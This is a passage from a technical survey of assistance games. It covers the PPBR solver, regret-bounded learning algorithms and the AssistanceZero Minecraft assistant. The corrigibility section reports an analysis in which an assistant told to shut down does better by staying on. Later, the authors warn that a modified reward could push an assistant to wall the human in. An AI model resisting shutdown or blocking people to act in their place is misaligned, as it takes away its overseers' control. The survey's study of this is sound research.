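Let $L(\theta)$ be the set of human actions with the highest $Q_2$ under goal θ. A game is action-separable at state $s$ and belief $b$ if two conditions hold in the limit as $\beta_H$ and $\beta_R$ grow without bound:

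- no action belongs to $L(\theta)$ for more than one goal;
- for every goal θ and every action $a^H$ in $L(\theta)$, $\;\max_{a^R} Q^O(s, a^H, a^R; \theta) = V^O(s; \theta)$.

The equation means that, after the signal, the team can still get as much reward as if the assistant had known the goal from the start.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that, in an action-separable game, the teaching human and the pragmatic assistant form an optimal joint policy from $s$ and $b$ onwards. The proof has four steps:

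1. In the limit, the teaching human takes only actions in $L(\theta)$. Under any other goal, the probability of such an action falls to zero, so the assistant's belief in θ goes to 1.
2. The assistant then responds as if it had always known θ. Because the signal was free, the team earns $V^O(s;\theta)$.
3. No joint policy can earn more than this under any goal, since $V^O$ is the value with full information. The pair is therefore optimal.
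4. Like every best joint policy, the pair is also an equilibrium.

Repeated best responses can get stuck at a poor equilibrium in general. Here they can't, because one round already reaches the upper bound.

PPBR computes the sets $L(\theta)$ and checks both conditions. If both hold, the assistant looks up which goal the human's action identifies and acts on it. Otherwise, PPBR reports failure and returns no policy. The running time is proportional to $|\Theta| \cdot |A^H| \cdot |A^R|$ once the solver has the values $Q_0$ and $Q^O$, which it gets by solving ordinary MDPs for every goal.

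### The block-building test

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac test PPBR by calculation on the block game, without human participants. They start with two blocks in place because the earlier moves reveal nothing about the human's goal. The human does not care where the shape stands or which way it faces, so her first block is the same under both goals. Both shapes include a block above the first one and another beside it, so the assistant's first response is correct either way. They have the assistant place its block on top, and they leave out unlikely actions, such as starting a new pile far away.

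They then calculated the assistant's belief in the low shape after the human places one block at the side. The baseline was inverse optimal control (another name for inverse reinforcement learning), which corresponds to the literal assistant. They varied the initial belief between 0 and 1 and the human's rationality $\beta_H$, with $\beta_R = 1$. As $\beta_H$ increased, the literal assistant's belief levelled off at the ceiling, while the pragmatic assistant's belief passed one half and approached 1.

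How rational the human has to be depends heavily on the starting point. The values below come from their formulas with $\beta_R = 1$. The last column gives the $\beta_H$ above which the pragmatic assistant builds the low shape.

| Initial belief in the low shape | Ceiling for the literal assistant | Points gained by signalling the tall shape | Rationality needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.68 | about 1 |
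| 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.20 | about 10 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.017 | about 270 |

In the last row, a human who wants the tall shape must consistently place her block on top, even though the advantage of doing so is less than a fiftieth of a point. If she didn't, a block at the side would be weak evidence for the low shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac also varied $\beta_R$ for an initial belief of 0.01. The required $\beta_H$ grows exponentially as the imagined literal assistant becomes more reliable. It also grows without limit as that assistant becomes more random, because the human's choice then hardly affects its response.

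PPBR itself does not use these finite values and treats every signal as certain, which is risky with people who do not teach. If such a person wants the tall shape, she places her block at the side half the time, and the assistant then builds the low shape. The next table gives the chance of getting the right shape in this game when the human is perfectly rational and the initial belief matches how often people want each shape.

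| Initial belief in the low shape | Literal assistant | PPBR, human teaches | PPBR, human does not teach | Share of teachers at which PPBR breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 70% | 100% | 65% | 14% |
| 0.10 | 90% | 100% | 55% | 78% |
| 0.01 | 99% | 100% | 50.5% | 98% |

The literal assistant always builds the tall shape in these cases, which is usually what people want. PPBR lets the few who want the low shape get it, but it requires the others to signal correctly. Milli and Dragan warned of this danger, and the calculation shows that it is greatest where the literal assistant's initial belief is strongest.

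### How many games qualify

Each goal needs at least one action of its own, so a game with more goals than human actions cannot be action-separable. The cooking task with two recipes and two steps is action-separable if the players take turns and the assistant starts out considering both recipes equally likely. The human could not finish either meal alone, so the solitary human acts at random and the literal assistant learns nothing from her. The teaching human still has to allow for the assistant's mistakes. If she wants a sandwich, she starts with bread, because only a tomato from the assistant would then spoil the meal. If she wants soup, she starts with a tomato, because the assistant can then spoil the meal only by doing nothing. Her first action therefore reveals her goal without reducing the reward. With five recipes the game is not action-separable, because she has only four actions.

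The office-supply game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues does not meet the theorem's conditions for two reasons. It has infinitely many goals but only three human actions, and signalling reduces the human's reward. At θ = 0.49, the human loses 0.02 by making one item of each kind. The theorem requires exact equality, so even this small loss rules the game out.

When one action is optimal for several goals, the assistant can only narrow down the possible goals by observing it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this split leverage and leave it to future work, along with an algorithm that would identify the goal over several steps. The Minecraft game is an example, because it has far more goals than actions. A multi-step method would also have to account for what the assistant can learn later, which the QMDP shortcut ignores.

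A game that fails the test is not always hard, though. The block game is not action-separable at the start, because the first block reveals nothing. The team can still earn the full-information value, because the assistant does not need to know the goal until later.

Even in a game that qualifies, the human and the assistant must attach the same meaning to each signal. Fisac and colleagues give the example of a person who presses a blue or a red button to request a blue or a red object from a robot. Pressing blue for the red object would work equally well if both expected it. PPBR derives its signals from how the human would act alone, which Lazarski and Fernández Fisac treat as a natural reference point, but they did not test whether people arrive at the same signals. In the cooking game just described, the solution of Malik and colleagues has the human wait to signal a sandwich, an action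 that PPBR assigns to no goal.

### What "corrigible" means here

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call their assistant corrigible because the human can convey and achieve any of the possible goals, whatever the assistant believed at the start. In *One Step to Alignment* (2026), the thesis behind the paper, Lazarski explains that corrigible means responsive to correction.

In AI safety, corrigibility more often concerns shutdown. In the off-switch game, which the forum post *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* analyses, an assistant is corrigible if it gives the human the chance to switch it off before it acts. The post shows that this property fails easily in assistance games. Suppose a game lasts 100 rounds, and the assistant has one action worth −1 and another worth 1. If it proposes the harmful action and the human tells it to shut down, its best policy is to stay on and propose the other action,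 which might earn reward in the 99 remaining rounds. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) therefore makes deference and access to the off switch separate objectives that take strict priority over the task.

PPBR has no such objectives, and the block game has no off switch. The human can steer the assistant only among the goals on its list. The analysis gives her no action for requesting a third shape or telling the assistant to stop. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac expect a robot to usually lose confidence and do nothing after an action it can't explain, but their theorem does not cover this case.

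A further difficulty is that PPBR makes the assistant certain of the goal after one human action. In an assistance game, the assistant has an incentive to defer because it is uncertain about the goal, so PPBR removes that incentive. If the human's action was a mistake, the assistant cannot correct its belief, because under Bayes' rule a goal with probability zero stays at zero whatever the human does next.

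## Learning algorithms with proven guarantees for repeated assistance games

PPBR fails when the human has more goals than actions, but two players who repeat the game many times can still learn which goals are worth distinguishing and what each action should mean. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues present the first learning algorithms for this repeated game that run in polynomial time and provably approach a fixed fraction of the best achievable reward.

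The game lasts $T$ rounds, and each round has its own goal. In round $t$:

1. The human sees the goal $\theta^{(t)}$ and takes an action $a_H$.
2. The assistant sees this action, but not the goal, and responds with an action $a_A$.
3. Both receive the same reward $r(a_H, a_A; \theta^{(t)})$, which lies between 0 and 1.

The goals can change from round to round in any way, as long as the players' actions don't influence them. Unlike in the games described so far, the assistant sees the reward at the end of each round. It learns how well its response worked, but not how well another response would have worked.

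Suppose the human has one of ten repair jobs to do, all equally common, and can ring a bell once or twice. The assistant then brings one of three toolboxes, and the reward is 1 if the toolbox suits the job and 0 otherwise.

| Toolbox | Suits jobs |
|---|---|
| A | 1 to 5 |
| B | 6 to 10 |
| C | 3 to 8 |

The best joint policy, which succeeds every time, is to ring once for jobs 1 to 5 and twice for the others, and to bring A after one ring and B after two.

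### Assistance regret

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues measure success by assistance regret. A human policy maps goals to human actions, and an assistant policy maps human actions to responses. Let $G^*$ be the total reward that the best fixed pair of such policies, chosen with hindsight, would have earned over the $T$ rounds, and let $G$ be the total that the players did earn. For a factor α between 0 and 1, the regret is

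$$R_T^{\alpha} = \alpha\, G^* - G$$

If the players succeed in 700 of 1,000 rounds of the toolbox game, their regret is 300 for α = 1 and −68 for α = 1 − 1/e ≈ 0.632. An algorithm meets the standard in the long run if its regret grows more slowly than $T$, because the shortfall per round then shrinks to zero.

The standard can be low because a fixed joint policy has at most one response per human action. If ten equally common goals each need a different response and the human has only five actions, the best joint policy succeeds half the time, and 63% of that is about 32%.

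### Choosing a joint policy as a covering problem

With $N$ goals, $M_H$ human actions and $M_A$ assistant actions, the number of joint policies is

$$M_H^{N} \cdot M_A^{M_H}$$

For ten goals and five actions per agent, this is $5^{15}$, or about 3 × 10¹⁰. The planner can avoid searching over the human's policies because, once it has chosen the assistant's policy, it can find her best action for each goal separately, as in the modified Bellman update. It then has to search only the $M_A^{M_H}$ assistant policies. There are 3,125 of these with five actions per agent, but about 10²⁶ with twenty.

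To search this smaller space, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues write an assistant policy as a set $S$ of pairs, with one response for each human action. The human picks the pair $p$ that serves her goal best, so the set is worth

$$V_\theta(S) = \max_{p \in S} r(p; \theta)$$

This function is submodular, which means that adding an element to a set never helps more than adding it to a smaller set inside it. For every $S' \subseteq S$ and every new element $x$,

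$$V(S \cup \{x\}) - V(S) \;\leq\; V(S' \cup \{x\}) - V(S')$$

In the toolbox game, A on its own serves five jobs. If the assistant already brings C after one of the signals, A adds only jobs 1 and 2.

A greedy planner repeatedly adds whatever helps most at that moment. Here it starts with C, which serves six jobs, and then adds A or B, which serves two more. It ends with eight jobs out of ten and misses the optimum, but submodularity limits how much it can lose. Suppose the best $k$ choices are together worth $V^*$ and the greedy planner has reached $V$. Adding all $k$ of those choices would close the gap $V^* - V$. Their separate gains add up to at least as much as their joint gain, so at least one of them closes $1/k$ of the gap by itself. The greedy step is at least as good. After $k$ steps, the remaining gap is therefore at most

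$$\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{k}\right)^k V^*$$

which is 25% of the optimum for two choices, 33% for five and never more than $1/e$, or about 37%. The greedy planner thus secures at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%. The lecture notes *Submodular Functions and Their Applications* (2019) give this guarantee for problems that limit only the number of choices.

The toolbox game is such a problem because ringing the bell only sends a signal, so any toolbox can go with either signal. In most assistance games the human's action also contributes to the task, and the greedy planner can then lose more. Suppose the human wants tea or coffee with equal probability. She can switch on either a kettle or an urn. The assistant can add tea or coffee to the kettle, but the urn always makes tea. Tea from the kettle is worth 1, while coffee from the kettle and tea from the urn are each worth 0.99. The greedy planner reserves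 the kettle for tea, so she gets tea from the urn when she wants coffee, and the average reward is 0.5. Reserving the kettle for coffee would earn 0.99.

### Fractional policies and rounding

To keep the 63% in the general case, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use a method from Si Salem, Özcan and colleagues (2023), in *Online Submodular Maximization via Online Convex Optimization*. The planner works with a fractional policy $y$, which gives each pair of actions a weight. The weights for each human action add up to 1. If $r_1 \geq r_2 \geq \dots$ are the rewards of all the pairs under goal θ, from highest to lowest and with a zero at the end, the fractional policy has the value

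$$\tilde{V}_\theta(y) = \sum_{k} (r_k - r_{k+1}) \min\Big\{1, \sum_{i \leq k} y_i\Big\}$$

When all rewards are 0 or 1, this function is the total weight on pairs that suit the goal, capped at 1. It equals $V_\theta$ for a policy with no fractions. The function is concave, so the planner can improve $y$ after each round with standard methods such as gradient ascent, whose regret grows only as $\sqrt{T}$.

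The players need an actual policy in every round, so the planner rounds $y$ at random and loses reward in this step. Suppose $y$ puts weight ½ on A and ½ on B after either signal. Every job then has total weight 1. If the planner rounds the two signals independently, it assigns the same toolbox to both half the time, so each job succeeds with probability ¾. With $k$ signals and weight $1/k$ on the right response to each, the probability is $1 - (1 - 1/k)^k$, the same expression as for the greedy planner. Si Salem and colleagues prove that a suitable rounding method always keeps at least $1 - 1/e$ of the fractional value. A planner that controls both players therefore has regret of order $M_H \sqrt{T \log M_A}$ for α = 1 − 1/e.

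The rounding pseudocode in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* splits $y$ into complete policies and picks one of them. If these were "always bring A" and "always bring B", each job would succeed only half the time, which is below the guarantee. The proof uses swap rounding, a known procedure that avoids this problem by exchanging single responses between policies. The error therefore seems to be in the pseudocode and not in the theorem, but it matters to anyone implementing the method.

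### Two players who learn separately

In the actual game, nobody controls both players. The human can still run the planner by herself because its updates depend only on past goals, which she has seen. In each round, she takes the action prescribed by the planner's policy for the human. The assistant never sees the goals, so it has to find the matching responses by trial and error.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that the regret then splits into separate parts:

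$$R_T^{\alpha} \;\leq\; R^{\text{planner}} + R^{\text{track}}(S) + \delta T$$

Here $R^{\text{planner}}$ is the regret of the planner that controls both players. The planner switches policies more than $S$ times with probability at most δ, and $R^{\text{track}}(S)$ is the assistant's shortfall against the best sequence of policies with $S$ switches. Switches hurt performance because they change what the human's actions mean. If the planner swaps the two signals in the toolbox game, the assistant brings the wrong toolbox until it relearns what they mean.

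The planner should therefore switch rarely, and the assistant should adapt quickly. For the planner, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues choose an update rule that usually leaves $y$ unchanged. They also round with the same random numbers every time, so the policy changes only if $y$ does. The number of switches is then of order $\sqrt{M_A M_H T}$, up to a logarithmic factor. The assistant runs a separate copy of Fixed-Share for each human action. This standard learning algorithm keeps some weight on every response, so the assistant can return to one that has become useful again.

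Fixed-Share's regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds times the number of switches. Since the number of switches itself grows as $\sqrt{T}$, the result is $\sqrt{T \cdot \sqrt{T}} = T^{3/4}$. The full bound for α = 1 − 1/e is

$$O\!\left(M_H^{5/4} M_A^{3/4}\, T^{3/4} \log(M_A T) + M_A M_H \sqrt{T}\right)$$

Regret from separate learning can grow more slowly than this. *Decentralized Cooperative Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Information Structure* (2021) studies a simpler game in which a leader acts, followers see the action and respond, and nobody has a private goal. Regret in that game grows only as $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors. Those players are looking for one best combination of actions, whereas the assistant has to keep up with a code that changes while it learns.

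### A faster rate with a shared code

The rate improves to $\sqrt{T}$ if the players agree before the game on a map from sequences of human actions to assistant policies and on a random string of human actions that serves as an alarm. Whenever the planner switches policies, the human plays the alarm and then the sequence that encodes the assistant's new policy. The assistant can then decode the policy without trial and error and follow it until the next alarm.

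With five actions each and a million rounds, the alarm takes 18 actions and the policy another five. The players may earn nothing in these 23 rounds, since the human's actions ignore her goals. The alarm is long enough that the probability of it occurring by accident in ordinary play is at most $1/T$. The bound becomes

$$O\!\left(M_H \sqrt{M_A T}\,\left[\sqrt{M_A} + \sqrt{M_H}\, \log(M_A T) \log T\right]\right)$$

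No algorithm can improve on $\sqrt{T}$ by more than logarithmic factors. Even if the human has only one action and the assistant only has to guess which of two goals is more common, the assistant needs many rounds to tell a small difference from chance. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave open whether players can reach $\sqrt{T}$ without first agreeing on a code.

Both bounds are informative only for very long games. Rewards never exceed 1 per round, so a regret bound is useful only when it is below $T$. If each player has five actions and the constant hidden in the $O$ notation is 1, the first bound falls below $T$ after about 230 billion rounds and the second after about 80 million. Actual learning could be much faster, because these are worst-case bounds and their dependence on the number of actions may be loose. The number of goals does not appear in either bound.

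### Why efficient algorithms stop at 63%

The toolbox game is an instance of the maximum coverage problem, which asks for $k$ sets that together cover as many elements as possible. The jobs are the elements, the toolboxes are the sets, and $k$ is the number of signals. Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that it is NP-hard to distinguish collections in which some $k$ sets cover every element from collections in which no $k$ sets cover noticeably more than 63% of the elements.

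Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use this to show that no efficient learner can do better in general. Suppose a learner could achieve low regret for some α above 1 − 1/e. Then one could solve a coverage problem by turning it into an assistance game, simulating both players on random goals for a polynomial number of rounds, and checking every joint policy they use. If $k$ sets cover everything, the players will probably use a policy that succeeds for noticeably more than 63% of the goals. If no $k$ sets cover more than 63%, no such policy exists. The simulation would therefore be a fast randomized algorithm for an NP-hard problem that never wrongly answers yes. RP is the class of problems that such algorithms can solve, so this would imply RP = NP, which most researchers believe is false.

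The hardness result applies to games with many actions. When each player has five actions, the planner can evaluate all 3,125 assistant policies after every round, so it needs no fractional policies and can aim for the full optimum. As with Dec-POMDPs, large games that arise in practice may be easier than the worst case.

### Goals that depend on the past

The guarantees also require that the goals do not depend on what the players have done. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use a game to show what can go wrong otherwise. In this game, the assistant has to name the goal, and the human's actions are only signals. Suppose there are six goals and five signals, and an adversary who knows the history picks each goal.

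In every round, the adversary can choose a goal that the assistant names correctly with probability at most one half. If the assistant named each of five goals correctly more than half the time, each would need a different signal after which the assistant names it with probability above one half. No signal would be left for the sixth goal, so the assistant would name it correctly less than half the time. In hindsight, a fixed joint policy that ignores the rarest goal succeeds in at least five sixths of the rounds. For α = 1, the players therefore fall short of this policy by at least 5/6 − 1/2 = 1/3 per round on average, however long they play.

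The argument is much weaker against the standard the algorithms are meant to reach, which is 63% of the optimum. Against that standard, the same calculation gives a loss of only about 0.03 per round for six goals and none for four or fewer.

Ordinary users' goals often depend on what the assistant has done. For example, someone who receives the wrong toolbox may next want to exchange it. The positive results do not cover this case, even though these users, unlike the adversary in the proof, do not choose their goals to defeat the assistant.

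### What the model asks of the human

Each round consists of one action and one response, and only what the players have learned carries over to the next. In the cooking task, by contrast, the bread on the counter limits what the players can still make. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues suggest extending their work to longer interactions under a single goal and to games in which the assistant also has private information.

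The demands on the human are a larger obstacle to practical use. She has to run the planner, updating a fractional policy after every round and rounding it with stored random numbers. To get the faster rate, she also has to send coded messages. The assistant has more flexibility, since it can use any algorithm with the best possible tracking regret. A designer would want the human to have that flexibility instead, because a designer controls only the assistant. The paper is theoretical and has no experiments with simulated or real people.

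Part of the result still holds if the human ignores the prescribed algorithm. If her policy is fixed, the assistant's tracking bound is of order $M_H \sqrt{M_A T \log(M_A T)}$. With five actions for each player, and again taking the hidden constant to be 1, this falls below $T$ after roughly a thousand rounds. The assistant learns a best response to her policy but can't improve that policy. If she always rings once in the toolbox game, the assistant learns to bring C and succeeds 60% of the time.

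*Achieving Alignment Through Adaptive Play* (Isa, Burden and Ratliff, 2026) studies a different model that requires less of the human. The helper sees a person's actions but never her costs. An exoskeleton, for example, can measure how someone walks but not how much effort it takes. The helper announces a rule for how it will respond to changes in her action, waits while she adapts to it, and then tries another rule.

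A small example shows why this can work. Suppose the person chooses a number $x$, the helper chooses a number $u$, and the cost is $(x-1)^2 + (u-2)^2$. The helper never sees the cost, and the person always chooses the $x$ that minimizes it, given how the helper sets $u$. The helper starts at $u = 0$, so she chooses $x = 1$ and the cost is 4. The helper now raises $u$ by one unit for every unit she adds to $x$. Her best choice becomes $x = 2$, which brings $u$ to 1 and the cost to 2. If the helper then reverses the rule and lowers $u$ as $x$ rises, she returns to $x = 1$, which brings $u$ to 2 and the cost to zero.

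Isa and colleagues prove that the cost approaches its minimum if it is smooth and satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which rules out points where the slope is zero but the cost is not minimal. A poster of the same work by Isa (2026) adds the assumption that the helper's rules are suitably aligned with directions of improvement. The excess cost then shrinks by a constant factor with each new rule, down to a noise floor if the person adapts erratically. Isa and colleagues tested the method with 80 people and with a reinforcement learning agent that balanced a pole on a cart, and reported consistent convergence in both. However, the hidden cost must stay fixed and the actions must be continuous, so the method does not apply to a choice among three toolboxes.

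## AssistanceZero and the Minecraft building game

The solvers with proven guarantees handle an assistance game only if there are few possible goals, if one human action reveals the goal, or if the players can repeat the game an enormous number of times. Laidlaw and colleagues gave up such guarantees to tackle a much larger game. By their count, earlier work on assistance games used fewer than 20 possible goals. Their solver, AssistanceZero, trains a neural network to predict what the human wants and will do next, then uses these predictions to plan with a tree search. They tested it in a simplified version of Minecraft, a computer game about building with cubic blocks. The assistant has to help a human build a house without seeing the plan.

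### The building game

The Minecraft Building Assistance Game takes place in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells. Each cell contains one of ten block types, including air. At each step, a player can do nothing, move one cell in any of six directions, place a block of a chosen type in a chosen cell, or break the block in a chosen cell. An episode ends when the house is complete or after 1,500 steps.

Laidlaw and colleagues report over 20,000 possible actions, which appears to include giving blocks to the other player. With 1,100 cells and ten block types, there are 11,000 ways to place a block, 11,000 ways to give one, 1,100 ways to break one and seven other actions. In the experiments, both players have unlimited blocks and can't give them to each other, which leaves about 12,000 actions. Most of these are impossible at any moment, because players can reach only nearby cells and can't, for instance,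 break air.

The reward parameter θ is a blueprint that specifies the right block for every cell. The blueprints are houses that people built for CraftAssist, a research platform for Minecraft assistants from Facebook AI's *CraftAssist, a platform for collaborative AI bots in Minecraft* (2019). A player can tell a CraftAssist bot what to do by text chat, but the assistant in the building game must infer the blueprint from the human's actions alone. Laidlaw and colleagues scaled down the larger houses to fit into 9 × 8 × 8 cells and set some aside for testing.

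An experienced assistant is less uncertain than the figure of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals suggests, because nearly all of these blueprints would be random heaps of blocks. Real houses have floors, straight walls and roofs, and an assistant can learn such regularities from the training houses. Jobs differ in how much knowledge of the particular house they require, from very little for digging the foundation to a lot for adding the final decorations.

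The reward depends on the edit distance $d(s, \theta)$, the smallest number of place and break actions that would turn the present grid into the blueprint. Both players receive the amount by which this distance falls in a step:

$$R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta) = d(s, \theta) - d(s', \theta)$$

The paper's printed formula has the two terms in the opposite order, which would reward mistakes. The intended sign is clear because Laidlaw and colleagues state that a correct place or break action earns 1 and an incorrect one earns −1.

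Laidlaw and colleagues are less consistent about the reward for a block of the wrong type. Suppose a player puts wood in an empty cell where the blueprint has stone. Under the edit distance, the reward would be -1, because somebody now has to break the wood before placing the stone. Their appendix, however, gives the reward as 0, as if they were counting wrong cells instead of missing actions. The instructions for the published code, *Minecraft Building Assistance Game*, refer to recorded human games whose file names contain "place_wrong_reward_-1", so at least some of the data seem to follow the stricter rule. The examples below use 0.

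### Why a standard learning method builds nothing

In the first experiments, the human is a program with a fixed policy that imitates recorded human players. The assistant's problem is then the assistance POMDP, and deep reinforcement learning often works well on POMDPs too large for exact planning. Laidlaw and colleagues started with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the single-agent counterpart of the MAPPO method that You and colleagues ran on the traveller problem. PPO plays many episodes with its current policy, estimates whether each action led to more or less reward than expected, and shifts the policy slightly towards the better actions. It has no model of the environment and doesn't plan ahead.

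PPO easily learns to build a house in this game when it can see the blueprint, but it was no help as an assistant that couldn't see the blueprint. The first version built 0.0% of the house, and the human placed and broke 203 blocks, compared with 200 when building alone.

Laidlaw and colleagues blame the noise in the reward. Suppose the assistant considers placing stone in an empty cell, and in situations like this one the blueprint has stone there 60% of the time, air 30% and wood 10%. The average reward is

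$$0.6 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-1) + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.3$$

(or 0.2 if wood in place of stone scores −1). Placing the stone is therefore a good idea, but PPO receives individual rewards of 1, 0 or −1 rather than this average. Their standard deviation is 0.9, three times the average, so PPO would need about 36 such attempts before the average was two standard errors above zero. The actual signal is noisier still, because the reward also includes whatever the human gained or lost, both at that step and at the later steps that PPO takes into account.

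At the start of training, the assistant cannot tell what to build, and most of the blocks it places are wrong. The clearest pattern in its experience is that placing and breaking blocks lowers its reward, so it learns to do neither. After that, it gets little evidence about which blocks would have been right.

Laidlaw and colleagues tried three remedies. They first removed the network's memory, which raised the assistant's share of the house slightly, to 2.2%, even though this should hurt an agent that has to remember what the human did. Next, they rewarded the assistant only for its own place and break actions, which raised its share to 3.5%. Finally, they added a training signal that compares the type of each block the assistant places with the type in the blueprint, so that the assistant can learn even from wrong blocks. With this signal, which they faded out over the first two million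 steps, the share reached 7.2%, PPO's best result.

The second remedy changes the reward, and Laidlaw and colleagues warn that an assistant trained this way no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous, because it may have an incentive to stop the human from acting so that it can act in her place. The shared reward counts a correct block equally whoever places it, so an assistant that walled the human in would lose the reward from everything she could have built. Under the changed reward, it would lose nothing and would have more blocks left to place itself. Without the change, though, their PPO assistants mostly stood still, moved around, or placed and broke the same block over and over.

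In a larger comparison of 21 versions of PPO, only two built more than 1% of the house. The worst scored −14.4%, meaning it undid far more than it built. Predicting the goal is not enough, because PPO has no mechanism that makes the policy act on the prediction. When Laidlaw and colleagues also trained the best PPO network to predict the blueprint, the share of the house it built fell from 7.2% to 2.8%. Small differences between the versions may be due to chance, however, since what appears to be the same combination of settings built 3.5% of the house in the main comparison and 0.0% in the larger one.

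### Four predictions from one network

AlphaZero can search ahead in chess because the rules determine the next position and the winner. In the building game, the next state depends on what the human does and the reward depends on the blueprint, and the assistant knows neither. AssistanceZero therefore learns to predict both, separately from learning how to act.

Its neural network reads the history $h$ of the game so far. At each step, the input for every cell includes the block it contains, the player standing there, if any, and the player who last placed or broke a block there. Six layers combine information from neighbouring cells, and two memory layers carry information from one step to the next. Four separate output stages, called heads, then use the result:

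- The policy head gives a probability $\pi(a^R \mid h)$ for each action of the assistant.
- The value head gives a single number $\hat{V}(h)$, the discounted reward that the team can expect from now on.
- The goal head gives a distribution $\hat{p}(\theta \mid h)$ over blueprints.
- The human-action head gives a probability $\hat{p}(a^H \mid h)$ for each action the human might take next.

AlphaZero has the first two heads, and Laidlaw and colleagues added the others. The solver already has a human model, but that model only gives the human's action for a known blueprint. To predict her next action without knowing the blueprint, the assistant would have to average the model's predictions over all possible blueprints, weighted by their probabilities. The last head, the human-action head, learns this average directly from examples.

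*BetaZero* (2023) had already combined tree search and a neural network for single-agent POMDPs. MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own model of the environment, does not fit the assistance game because it assumes that the agent sees the full state and that the current state and the agent's action determine the next state.

### A separate guess for each cell

Instead of a probability for each blueprint, the goal head outputs ten probabilities for each of the 1,100 cells, one per block type, and treats the cells as independent:

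$$\hat{p}(\theta \mid h) = \prod_{c} \hat{p}_c(\theta_c \mid h)$$

Here $\theta_c$ is the right block for cell $c$. This reduces the belief to 11,000 numbers, but it can't represent how the cells depend on one another. Suppose a roof of ten cells is either all stone or all wood, with equal probability. The goal head can only give each cell a 50% chance of stone and a 50% chance of wood. Together, these predictions make all 1,024 combinations of stone and wood equally likely, so the two possible roofs get a total probability of 0.2%.

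The error does not affect the estimated reward of a single action. Placing or breaking a block changes one cell, so its expected reward depends only on the probabilities for that cell. Placing stone in the first roof cell has an expected reward of 0.5 whether or not the other nine cells must match it.

If the human places stone in one roof cell, the other nine must be stone too. Applying Bayes' rule to each cell independently would miss this dependence and leave the other nine at a 50% probability of stone. AssistanceZero avoids this problem because its network predicts all the cells anew from the whole history at every step, rather than updating its old belief. If the network has seen enough roofs in training, it can raise the probability of stone in all ten cells at once.

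A video on Laidlaw and colleagues' project page shows this kind of inference. The assistant has built the stone walls of a house one block too high. After the human breaks one of the extra blocks, the assistant helps her break the rest.

### Searching with a simulated human

To choose an action, AssistanceZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search. Each node in the tree is a possible history, and each branch is a pair of actions, one for each player. One simulation works as follows:

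1. Start at the present history and choose the assistant action with the highest score.
2. Draw a human action at random from the probabilities of the human-action head.
3. Compute the next state from the two actions, and estimate the reward by averaging over the predictions of the goal head.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 until the simulation reaches a history that is not yet in the tree. Add it as a node and run the network on it to get all four predictions.
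5. Add the value head's estimate for the new node to the discounted rewards on the way there, and update the averages along the path.

The score in step 1 is

$$Q(h, a^R) + c\, \pi(a^R \mid h)\, \frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(h, b)}}{1 + N(h, a^R)}$$

where $Q$ is the average return of the action so far, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, $N$ is the number of times the search has tried an action at this node, and $c$ is a constant, here 1. The second term directs the search to actions that the policy head considers promising. After 25 simulations through a node, an untried action with a policy probability of 0.2 gets a bonus of 1, while one with a probability of 0.001 gets 0.005. The search can therefore work with 100 simulations, even though there are thousands of actions, because it hardly looks at most of them. It also splits the choice in two, picking the type of action first (placing, breaking or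 a particular move) and the cell and block type second.

After the last simulation, the assistant draws its action with probability proportional to $N^{1.5}$, where $N$ is the number of visits to that action. An action with twice as many visits as another is about 2.8 times as likely to be chosen.

POMCP draws a complete goal at the start of each simulation. AssistanceZero can't do this well, because drawing each cell separately would combine parts of different houses into one that no human would build. Instead, it can draw the human's next action from $\hat{p}(a^H \mid h)$, add it to the history, and draw the following action from the new prediction. If the predictions are exact, this gives the same distribution of action sequences as drawing a goal first. In practice they are not exact, and the two added heads can disagree. For example, one might predict that the human will place wood in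 a cell where the other predicts stone.

The search can also account for what the assistant will learn later. Suppose the assistant doesn't know whether the walls should be stone or wood. In some simulations, it digs the foundation first while the simulated human places a wall block. The next node's history includes that block, which makes the goal head's prediction about the walls more certain, and the node's value can reflect that added certainty. Digging first may then score higher than guessing the material now. PPBR, by contrast, plans as if all uncertainty will be resolved after one step.

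### Less noise in the reward estimates

PPO has to discover from many noisy outcomes that placing stone in the example is worth 0.3. AssistanceZero computes this number from the goal head:

$$\hat{R}(h, a^H, a^R) = \sum_{\theta} R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)\, \hat{p}(\theta \mid h')$$

where $h'$ is the history that includes the two new actions. The sum formally covers every blueprint, but since each action changes at most one cell, only the ten probabilities for that cell matter.

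Some noise remains, because $h'$ includes a human action that the simulation has drawn at random. Suppose the assistant places stone in the cell, and the human does one of two things elsewhere, each with probability one half. The first would change the probabilities for the cell, and the second would change them in the opposite direction:

| | Stone | Air | Wood | Expected reward for placing stone |
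|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the human acts | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| After her first possible action | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| After her second possible action | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.15 | −0.25 |

The average over her two actions is still 0.30. But with only 100 simulations, the search may try an action just once or twice. If the first attempt returns −0.25, the search might not try that action again.

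In the building game, the reward is the sum of a part that depends on the human's action and a part that depends on the assistant's. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore estimate the two parts with different beliefs:

$$\hat{R}(h, a^H, a^R) = \sum_{\theta} \left[ R^H(s, a^H; \theta)\, \hat{p}(\theta \mid h') + R^R(s, a^R; \theta)\, \hat{p}(\theta \mid h) \right]$$

The assistant's part now uses the belief from before the human's action and is 0.30 in every simulation. This is correct on average because the assistant acts without knowing the blueprint, so its action carries no information about the blueprint.

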